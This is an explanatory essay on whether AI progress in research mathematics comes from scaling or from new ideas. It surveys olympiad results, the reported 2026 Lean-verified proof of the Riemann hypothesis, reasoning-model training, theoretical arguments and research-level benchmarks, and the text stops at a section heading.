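# Does research mathematics by AI need only more scale, or new ideas? The evidence for each view

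## What the dispute is about

Computer programs have proved theorems of logic since the 1950s, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through the many cases of the Four Color Theorem. Those programs followed fixed rules written by people. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce text, came to mathematics much later. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school students, reaching gold-medal level. Few mathematicians had expected that so soon. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* pointed out that this didn't mean AI would do much for research, which deals with open questions rather than puzzles with known answers.

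Through 2026, AI systems solved open problems, first minor ones and later famous ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A day later, the two organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

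People have disagreed for some years about what AI needs to get from contest problems to research mathematics. Supporters of the scaling view think existing methods are enough, given more computing, more data and better engineering. Supporters of the new-ideas view think research mathematics needs a conceptual advance that scaling up known methods will not supply. In December 2024, the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley, hosted a debate on a version of this question (*Debate*, 2024). The motion was that the current way of scaling LLMs suffices to generate the new proof techniques that major open conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, require. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued for the motion and Tom McCoy of Yale University argued against it.

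That motion joins a claim about how to build AI systems to a claim about the mathematics they produce. There was little reason to separate the two in 2024, but there is now, after the proofs of 2026. The old question of whether the gap would close has become several questions. Did larger versions of known systems close it, or did some new method that a laboratory found along the way? Do the proofs contain new mathematical ideas, or do they combine old ones? And has the gap closed at all, given that mathematicians also choose their problems and invent the concepts needed to state them?

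### Two meanings of "conceptual advance"

An advance in method is a new idea about how to build or train AI systems, rather than a larger version of an existing system. A new mathematical idea is a concept, construction or connection in a proof that was not in the earlier literature. A system can have either without the other. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes two Google DeepMind systems that illustrate this.

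AlphaGeometry solves olympiad geometry problems by combining a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine derives every consequence of the points and lines in a problem but cannot add new points, which many proofs need. The language model suggests points to add, and the engine then starts again. Human proofs were too scarce to train this model, so its developers generated synthetic ones in bulk. The system was an advance in method, but its results were solutions to contest problems. FunSearch produced new mathematics with an off-the-shelf language model. Its developers asked the model repeatedly to improve short programs and kept the programs that scored best. This yielded cap sets (collections of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line) larger than any previously known. The contrast is not perfect, since the developers also had to design the loop around the model.

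A case from December 2025 may be cleaner. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, reported that GPT-5, a commercial model, had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. Peer review was still pending when The Decoder published *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

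The distinction between new ideas in mathematics and new ideas in AI design matters for the Riemann hypothesis. In March 2026 Terence Tao of UCLA, a Fields Medalist, said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are "pretty sure" that a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quoted the remark after Alpöge's announcement. Even if Tao was right and the proof contains new mathematics, that would not support the new-ideas view, which is about how to build the AI. If a larger but otherwise familiar system came up with the new mathematics, the scaling view would be correct. Conversely, a system with a radically new design might produce a proof that uses only familiar mathematics.

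A new mathematical idea can also be quite small, such as a larger cap set rather than a theory. Ju and Dong note that FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve depend on a scoring function, and find particular objects without formulating the concepts that connect one part of mathematics with another. Theory-building is the work of inventing those concepts, through definitions, conjectures and frameworks, and a system might be very good at proofs but poor at theory-building.

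### What "scale" can mean

Until about 2024, scaling language models usually meant increasing model size (the number of adjustable parameters) and the amount of training data. Willison (2024) summarised an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, who observed that no laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4 by adding data, parameters and training time, and that the discussion had shifted to "inference scaling".

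Inference scaling means using more test-time compute, the computing used while the system answers, so that the model can reason for longer or make many attempts at the same problem. A laboratory can also use more computing for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises on problems. It can also run more agents, which are copies of the model that work on different parts of a problem and exchange results. Model size, data, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the number of agents can each grow independently, so scaling may have stopped working for one but not for another.

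If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at one in 100,000 and k at one million, that chance is above 99.99 per cent. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts pass@k. In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto expected the systems of the day to resolve some mildly interesting conjectures at "pass at 1 million or something like that". Repeated attempts don't help if p is zero, and even when one succeeds, somebody or something has to pick out the correct proof from a million candidates.

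The date of the list of known methods also matters. A sceptic who said in 2023 that bigger models trained on more text would never do research mathematics could point to reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024, as the missing new idea. By the time of the olympiad result, every leading laboratory was working on reasoning models, and doing more of this training counted as scaling. Mid-2025 is therefore a sensible date for the list.

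### How a reasoning model is trained and used

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes the model as a function p_θ from 𝒱^Fin to Δ(𝒱), where 𝒱 is the vocabulary of tokens, 𝒱^Fin is the set of finite sequences of tokens, Δ(𝒱) is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary, and θ is the model's parameters.

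Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters θ to improve its predictions. This produces a base model. When asked for a proof, a base model tends to produce text that resembles the proofs in its training data, whether or not the steps are valid.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

1. The model attempts a problem, usually by writing out a long chain of reasoning.
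2. An automatic check accepts or rejects the result, for example by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running a proof through Lean.
3. The training program adjusts θ so that the kind of reasoning behind accepted attempts becomes more probable.
4. The cycle repeats over a great many problems.

The model doesn't need worked solutions at this stage of training. Writing about o1, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, said that such training helps a model find and fix mistakes and break hard problems into simpler ones.

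AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that worked in Lean and reached silver-medal level at the 2024 olympiad, used the same principle. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), its developers put about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained it on them by reinforcement learning, as DeepMind had earlier trained AlphaZero to play Go. Faced with a hard problem, AlphaProof generated millions of similar problems and learned a strategy for the original by working on them. For the 2025 olympiad, DeepMind used Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose reasoning model that writes ordinary prose. Eom Sang-il of the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea said Deep Think was faster because it could cite known theorems as a mathematician would, whereas AlphaProof had to prove any that Lean's library lacked. Deep Think's higher score fits the scaling view,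 though the two systems faced different problems.

### The software around the model

Mathematicians who work with AI usually use an agent rather than a model alone. Liu defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything other than the model: the tools, the memory, the instructions and the rules for dividing work among several agents. Its basic operation is a loop in which the model reads its context (all the text currently available to it) and writes. When the output includes a request for a tool, such as a literature search, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Because the model works only from its context, Liu also describes a harness as a system for managing context that should supply everything useful for the task and nothing misleading.

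Rethlas, an open-source agent that Liu describes, is an example of this in mathematics. One agent writes a candidate proof as a series of lemmas. A second agent checks the proof in a fresh context, where it sees the proof and its references but not the reasoning behind it, and lists any errors and gaps. The first agent revises the proof until the second finds none. The checker gets a fresh context because a model that checks its own reasoning misses many of its flaws.

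A better harness can make a system stronger while θ stays the same. The scaling view includes better engineering, so most harnesses count as scale rather than as new ideas. This is generous to the scaling view, which could hardly be proved wrong if every new way of organising a model's work counted as engineering. A reasonable limit would be to count more attempts, more memory and more checking as engineering. A system able to learn something lasting from its own failures would then be an advance in method, unless known training methods already provided for it.

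### What Lean checks

In Lean, people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and what came before. The kernel is an older type of software than a language model and applies fixed rules literally. Developers have written it in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explained after the Riemann announcement.

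The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement at the top of the file, but it cannot check that this statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, well before there was a proof. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. On the day of the announcement, the mathematics writer Kit Yates stressed in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that experts would still have to check that Alpöge had proved the right theorem. Two independent tools then confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and separate programs checked the proof itself, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted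 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean thus gives very strong evidence that a theorem is true, but no evidence about whether the proof contains a new idea, or who or what supplied it. Lean is also used in training and search, where it provides the automatic check that reinforcement learning requires and picks out the correct proof from many incorrect ones.

### How research differs from the olympiad

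Liu compares contest mathematics with chess. Contests have a fixed syllabus, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of past problems to train on. Research problems differ in five ways.

Research problems come with no guarantee that a solution exists or that methods in the literature can reach it, and a statement may even be undecidable from the standard axioms, as the continuum hypothesis is. The method that settled one research problem often does not transfer to the next, whereas contest problems reuse tricks from earlier contests. A proof can run to hundreds of pages, the search for it can take an agent days and a person years, and a single wrong lemma invalidates everything built on it. Reward is sparse because it is hard to tell whether a partial result is worth anything. The data are also noisy, since papers contain errors and leave out the intuitions and failed attempts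 that led to the finished proofs.

Human careers show the same gap. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, quoted him in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (Scientific American, August 2025).

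Several of these differences affect training. Reinforcement learning works best with many problems and a reliable way to check answers, but research offers few problems and often no reliable check. In interviews that Epoch AI conducted after o1 appeared, Tao said that many research areas amount to "a dozen papers with relevant concepts and information", and that AI systems were bad at learning from an approach that had failed. Epoch AI listed possible remedies, such as recording mathematicians at work with AI or using formal verifiers to generate synthetic data, but left open whether they would be enough. The two views differ on why research is hard for AI. If the reason is a shortage of practice material and feedback, scale and engineering can make up for it. They won't be enough if some problems need a technique that no amount of practice on older ones will yield. Liu drew up the list of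 differences in November 2026, when many of the proofs already existed, to explain the difficulties and not to argue that AI cannot overcome them.

"Research" is also wider than problem solving. Liu divides it into a loop of six stages:

1. Discovery, in which mathematicians observe phenomena and propose conjectures to explain them.
2. Problem solving, in which they prove or disprove a conjecture or compute an answer.
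3. Verification, in which they check the solution.
4. Understanding, in which they work out why the proof holds, which idea in it is essential and how it connects to other results.
5. Communication, through papers, talks and teaching.
6. Application, to other problems in mathematics and to other subjects.

The agents that Liu helped to build address only problem solving and verification. For understanding as a goal in its own right, Liu refers readers to *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston. Tao made a similar point at a Stanford symposium, saying that the right measure of a proof is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions" (The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*). The Riemann proof fell short of that standard in early December 2026, because no human yet fully understood it. The other stages of research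 are not necessarily harder for AI. Evan Chen, an olympiad expert whom Epoch AI interviewed, thought that language models would be especially good at generating conjectures, because they can take in the literature of many fields at once.

### What each side predicted

The arguments about this in 2024 and 2025 did not divide neatly into two sets of predictions, and some were about AI in general. As 2025 began, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected modest returns, the AI researcher François Chollet held that more computing and data were not the answer, and Toby Pohlen of the AI company xAI argued that the evidence favored massive scale (The Decoder).

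Others made checkable claims about mathematics. In *Proof or Bluff*, an April 2025 discussion among Lean users, van Doorn (2025) noted that the best public models had scored under 2 points out of 42 on that year's USA Math Olympiad. He took this as support for his view that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier such as Lean, though he allowed that new techniques might help. Three months later OpenAI's model reached gold level at the IMO with proofs in ordinary English. This is evidence against needing a verifier to answer problems, but it doesn't show what role verifiers played in training. Bubeck called the result a "moon landing moment". In an article that August, Riehl doubted that one good exam result, perhaps obtained by generating several solutions and submitting the best, was much evidence about research. She did not say that AI needed a new design.

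Most of the forecasts about timing were too slow. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, told Epoch AI that AI would overtake humans at research in "about ten years or so". Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. That forecast is still open, because a mathematician directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis. In April 2026 Tao compared AI systems to jumping robots that could clear a wall no human could climb but were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". In the same Quanta article, Igor Pak of UCLA predicted that certain problems, such as whether π + e is rational, would stay unresolved for centuries and that AI would make no progress on them. One week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and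 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

But a person may have been wrong by nine years about when the proof would come and still right about what it would take. Judging the two views therefore requires comparing what each implies about things other than dates.

If the scaling view is correct, results should keep improving as laboratories spend more on training models and running them, and the same model should solve harder problems when it gets more attempts or more agents. Famous proofs by AI should turn out to have come from known methods used at larger scale. AI should also produce new mathematical ideas without anyone designing a system specially for that purpose.

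If the new-ideas view is correct, the gains from scale should level off. Reinforcement learning should make a model more reliable at what its base model could already do occasionally, and extra attempts should help only within that range. AI should mostly solve problems that need a combination of known techniques, and should lag far behind in building theory. Any success outside the base model's range should come from a change in method, so defenders of the view can respond to the Riemann proof by saying that Anthropic must have found the missing idea. Only knowledge of how Anthropic built and trained the model could refute them. That defense is not available for the cruder claim that there are things AI will never do because it does not really understand. Borcherds told Epoch AI that he gave little weight to mathematicians who made this claim, and he recalled strong chess players who had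 once said the same about computers and chess.

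## Arguments from theory

Some arguments on both sides do not depend on how any particular AI system performs, and several are older than language models. They are based on the history of AI, probability and theorems about computation. Few of them settle the question, usually because a premise is either doubtful for research mathematics or just as true of human mathematicians.

### A training signal from proof checking

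Because Lean can check formal proofs, reinforcement learning in mathematics doesn't need people to write or grade solutions. More computing power allows more attempts, which provide more training data, and the improved model can then attempt harder statements. If this is right, mathematics should suit scaling better than almost any other subject, because few others have such a reliable check.

Lean's check is real, but the cycle of training on accepted proofs may stall before it reaches research. A model that fails every attempt at a problem has no accepted proofs to learn from, so the method needs problems that the model can solve some of the time, followed by slightly harder ones. AlphaProof generated its own by creating variants of the problem it was trying to solve. Nobody has shown that every open problem can be reached through such a sequence. Lean's check also doesn't measure whether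 a theorem is dull or deep, so somebody has to choose which statements are worth attempting. That choice is part of theory-building, which the argument barely addresses.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known historical argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019). It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Sutton's four main cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal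 tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, human knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off while computing kept getting cheaper.

Sutton's cases do not include mathematics, so the argument also depends on mathematics resembling them. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a result at the end of every game. Contest problems with checkable answers are similar, but research is less so because it has few problems and sparse rewards. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), a repost of Sutton's essay, the economist Brad DeLong asked more generally what range of problems the lesson holds for.

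A supporter of the new-ideas view could also accept the whole of Sutton's essay. Hidden Markov models, value functions learned by self-play and convolutional networks were all new ideas about how to build AI, and Sutton did not object to ideas of that kind. He wanted researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover structure, and not their own discoveries. This is good advice against hand-coding mathematical knowledge, but it leaves open whether language models with reinforcement learning are already the general method that mathematics needs, or whether another method will have to replace them, as deep learning displaced earlier methods in speech recognition.

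### Repeated attempts and long chains of steps

The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which depends heavily on p, the chance of success per attempt. If p is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 attempts give about a 63 per cent chance of success, and 50,000 attempts give more than 99 per cent. If p is 10^−12, 10,000 attempts give about one chance in 100 million, and a 63 per cent chance takes a trillion attempts. If each attempt cost one cent, the 63 per cent chance would cost $100 in the first case and $10 billion in the second.

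For an unsolved problem, nobody knows p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If 10,000 attempts all fail, p is probably below about 3 in 10,000, but that result is almost as likely if p is one in a million as if it is one in a trillion. This also limits what pass@k experiments can prove about a model's abilities.

A supporter of scaling can reply that p is not fixed, because better training and breaking up the problem both raise it. Suppose a proof needs three ideas and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding each in a given attempt. The chance of finding all three in one attempt is 10^−12, so the model would need about a trillion attempts on average. But if the system can recognise each idea when it appears and keep it, it needs about 10,000 attempts per idea on average, or 30,000 altogether.

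The hard part is recognising which ideas are useful. A checker can establish that a lemma is true but not that it will be useful. In Danus, a successor to Rethlas, several agents work in parallel and store every lemma that passes a check. In one run that Liu describes, Danus stored 3,157 checked facts, of which the main theorem needed 499. So a system can manage without being good at predicting which lemmas will be useful, provided that it can produce true lemmas easily and the useful ones are among them.

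One argument against language models is that errors multiply over a long proof. If each step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a proof of 100 steps is entirely correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For 499 steps, the probability is below 1 per cent.

The arithmetic is right only if nobody checks the steps until the end. Suppose a perfect checker examines each step and the model may retry a rejected step once. The chance of failing a step twice is 1 in 10,000, so a 100-step proof succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If the checker instead lets through one wrong step in ten, and the model retries until each step passes, the finished proof is correct about 90 per cent of the time. Liu warns that in a large run a weak verifier lets false lemmas accumulate, which is a reason to use Lean or a stricter reviewer.

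Checking and retrying fix slips but do not supply a missing idea. If 99 of 100 steps are routine and the model has a 10^−12 chance of finding the other, the checker will correctly reject attempt after attempt at that step. Success then depends on the value of p for the hardest step, which neither calculation can provide.

### The size of the search

An alphabet of 50 symbols gives 50^n strings of length n. For n = 100 that is about 10^170, too many to try them all in a search for a proof. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, suggests that no shortcut will work in every case. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

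A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. It is NP-complete if every problem in NP also translates efficiently into it. Bounded proof search is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case of it would give a fast method for all of NP. That would show that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.

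Two philosophers, Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo, turned results of this type into an explicit argument about AI. In outline, Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, reasoned as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding which statements are provable accurately measures how hard it is.
2. For a wide range of mathematical theories, that complexity is high.
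3. If a problem has high complexity, no computer that people can build and use will solve arbitrary instances of it.
4. AI will therefore not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

The second premise has strong support. For the standard axioms of mathematics, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a statement is provable. An algorithm does exist for Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication. However, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that every such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, where c is a positive constant. The support is weaker for the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of length at most k, because it depends on the unproved belief that P ≠ NP. Without that assumption, Buss showed only that the time needed for first-order logic must grow at least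 linearly with k.

The argument is weakest where it moves from arbitrary instances to the problems mathematicians care about. A worst-case theorem describes an algorithm that must handle every statement, including ones no mathematician would ask about. Special cases can be much easier. Dean and Naibo give the example of the Lucas–Lehmer test, which decides whether a number of the form 2^m − 1 is prime far more easily than older general methods could. They take seriously the possibility that "naturally occurring" open questions are unusually easy, or unusually hard. *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (Azerbayev, 2022) describes a research programme on the same issue by Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medallist. Mathematicians work in a small region of interesting statements with satisfying proofs, and Gowers wants to know why humans can feasibly find proofs there,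 which would also help people who build machines to do so.

Worst-case hardness also applies to people, and Dean and Naibo expect proof discovery to stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for humans. But human mathematicians do find proofs, so the complexity theorems cannot explain why a machine should fail where a person succeeds. In 2024 Dean and Naibo knew of no high-profile open question whose resolution could reasonably be credited to computing technology, and they accepted that such a case would bear on their argument's relevance. Their examples of high-profile open questions included the Riemann hypothesis. The 2026 proof does not contradict any complexity theorem, but it makes it hard to keep using those theorems to predict which famous problems AI can solve.

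The search argument is stronger as an argument about heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search. Chess on a board of arbitrary size is EXPTIME-complete, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete, yet good heuristics for chess exist. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ganesalingam and gowers on automated theorem proving* made this point but denied that general theorem proving had heuristics as good. Gowers was more hopeful. For a 2017 talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, he planned to analyse how people shrink the search space, and he expected computers to surpass humans at finding proofs within a few decades.

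In August 2026 Gowers argued that language models still lacked a "nose", his word for the sense of when an approach is getting somewhere and when to drop it. In a blog post reported in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he gave two reasons. Published proofs leave out failed attempts, which Liu also noted, and a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning to prune. Some of his evidence is anecdotal. GPT-5.6 Pro would report that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first, but after five such reports there was still no progress. Gowers expected models to overcome this weakness, and suggested penalising them in training for exploring too many dead ends. That would add a new reward to a known method, so his diagnosis is compatible with the scaling view.

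### What a transformer can compute

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw on information from other positions, in parallel. But some reasoning is sequential. To work out where a ball under one of five cups ends up after a long list of swaps, a person follows the swaps one by one, and there can be many more swaps than the model has layers.

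Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much it helps a transformer to write intermediate tokens before it answers. The benefit depends on how the number of these tokens grows with the input length n. The last row of the table comes from a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
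|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class for circuits of fixed depth with simple logic gates and majority gates |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every task of the five-cups type; at most what takes roughly n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer program can compute |

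The limits in the first two rows exclude particular tasks only if certain complexity classes differ, as most researchers believe. Merrill and Sabharwal derived the middle rows from a general result. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate steps, and TIME(t(n)) the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

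TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

For the left-hand inclusion, they showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each new token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there and retrieves what the machine wrote. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary attention is enough when the number of steps is unlimited.

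These theorems show that a transformer that answers at once cannot do certain kinds of sequential reasoning, and that adding parameters within a fixed number of layers does not change this. Longer reasoning does, which removes one objection to the scaling view but also means that adding parameters alone cannot replace test-time compute. However, the positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. Similarly, a laptop can run any polynomial-time algorithm, but it cannot prove theorems without a program for doing so. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for polynomially many steps is probably infeasible in practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the formal results to trained models is a central challenge for the field.

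### Gödel's theorem

A more sweeping argument would put human mathematicians beyond the reach of any machine. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. It starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let F be a formal system with enough arithmetic, whose axioms and rules a computer can apply. If F is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction, there is a statement G that is true but that F cannot prove. The argument then runs:

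1. Suppose that some F captures everything a human mathematician can prove.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The third step is the disputed one. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if F is consistent, and the usual formal systems can prove that conditional themselves. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning. Nobody has written down such a description, and it might contain a contradiction. If the mathematician may assume consistency, a programmer can give the machine the same assumption as a new axiom. The enlarged system has its own unprovable statement, but the human has gained no advantage.

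Even a sound version of the argument would do little to support the new-ideas view, because it would rule out every possible computer program, including one with a radically new design. It also would not show that any particular open problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, was out of reach.

### The "convex hull" of existing mathematics

A narrower argument for the new-ideas view is that a model trained on existing mathematics can only interpolate, so it stays inside the "convex hull" of its training data. In Liu's survey of attitudes among mathematicians, two opposed camps use the phrase, one that wants to help AI escape the hull and one that expects it never to leave.

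In geometry, the convex hull of points x₁, …, xₙ is the set of all weighted averages λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. For points in a plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. To apply this to proofs, each proof must be represented as a point, and whether a new proof lies inside the hull of existing ones depends on the representation. If texts are written as strings of zeros and ones of equal length, with the digits as coordinates, every text is a corner of a many-dimensional cube. No corner is an average of other corners, so any new text lies outside the hull. If each text is represented only by its length, almost any new proof lies inside it.

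Transformers do compute some literal convex combinations. By Kolaitis and Sengupta's definitions, the weights in ordinary attention are positive and add up to one, so attention takes weighted averages of vectors. But these vectors represent the text in the model's current context, not its training data, and other operations in each layer can move the result outside the vectors' convex hull.

People who use the phrase may just mean that models recombine known techniques. But combining is much more powerful than averaging. Averages of 1 and 2 never exceed 2, whereas adding 1s and 2s produces every positive whole number. Every formal proof combines axioms and rules of inference, so a system with no limit on how it combined them could reach every provable theorem. The claim therefore has to be that models manage only short or familiar combinations, and experiments would have to test that.

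The premise about training is also out of date. It fits a base model, but reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own successful attempts, which may contain arguments nobody has published. A defender can reply that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already do, and pass@k experiments are meant to test this. The evidence from solved problems is mixed. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, sorts them into counterexamples and novel applications of known techniques, while Nature reported that an AI proof of Erdős problem 1196 used a strategy that surprised specialists.

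Gowers proposes a non-geometric test. He will accept that models have cleared the hurdle when one produces a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had considered trying.

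## Benchmarks from olympiad to research level

Gowers's test applies to one proof at a time and depends on whether the proof surprises him. A benchmark is less personal because it is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. People can use it to compare different systems, or this year's systems with last year's. Scores rose very fast between 2024 and 2026, but benchmarks differ in what they ask for and who marks the answers, and some of the best-known scores are weaker evidence than they look.

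### Olympiad and contest scores

A perfect score at the IMO is 42 points, seven for each problem. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28, one point short of gold (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026, *RIEMANN-BENCH*). Google DeepMind had two mathematicians, one of them Gowers, mark the proofs by the olympiad's rules. In 2025 OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think both scored 35. IMO coordinators certified DeepMind's result, while former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, as Liu notes.

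Other systems soon did as well. DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached gold level on the 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard contest for North American undergraduates. AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean, eight by the end of the contest and four in the following days. By then contest problems hardly distinguished the best systems, so researchers needed harder ones.

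### Research-level sets

The first large set was FrontierMath, from Epoch AI. It has several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI released Riemann-Bench in April 2026. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presented a much larger collection in May, written by more than 60 mathematicians. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) followed in August with theorems from theoretical computer science.

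| Set | Problems | What the system must produce | Marker | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 50, later 43 | A number or formula | A program | About 5% (July 2025), 48% (May 2026), 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Riemann-Bench | 25 | A number or formula | A program | 6% (April 2026) |
| Soohak Challenge | 340 | A final answer | A language model with the correct answer | 30.4% (May 2026) |
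| TCS-Bench | 300 | A proof | A language model with the published proof | 71% (August 2026) |

The first three sets check only the final answer, which a model can get right without a proof. It might work out a few small cases by computer, spot a pattern and guess the general formula. A correct guess would get full marks, but a mathematician would still have to prove the formula.

### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

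Tier 4 shows the most striking rise in the table. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that scores rose from about 5 per cent at the launch to 97.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The intermediate score of 48 per cent came from Google's AI co-mathematician, which is an agent rather than a model on its own.

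The last two scores are not on the same scale, however. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If a problem's official answer is wrong, a system that solves it correctly is marked wrong. If 42 per cent of the official answers in the old Tier 4 had been wrong, a system that solved every problem would have scored 58 per cent, and the 48 per cent from May would have been close to the maximum. The real effect was probably smaller, since not every error changes an answer and the 42 per cent includes the easier tiers. Still, some of the jump between May and September may be due to the corrections rather than better AI.

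OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see some of its problems and solutions, as *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper adds that short, checkable answers suit reinforcement learning. A laboratory can therefore train a model on many problems of the same type without using the test problems, and the score may then overstate how well the model handles research questions that lack such answers.

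### Riemann-Bench and the "qualitative difference"

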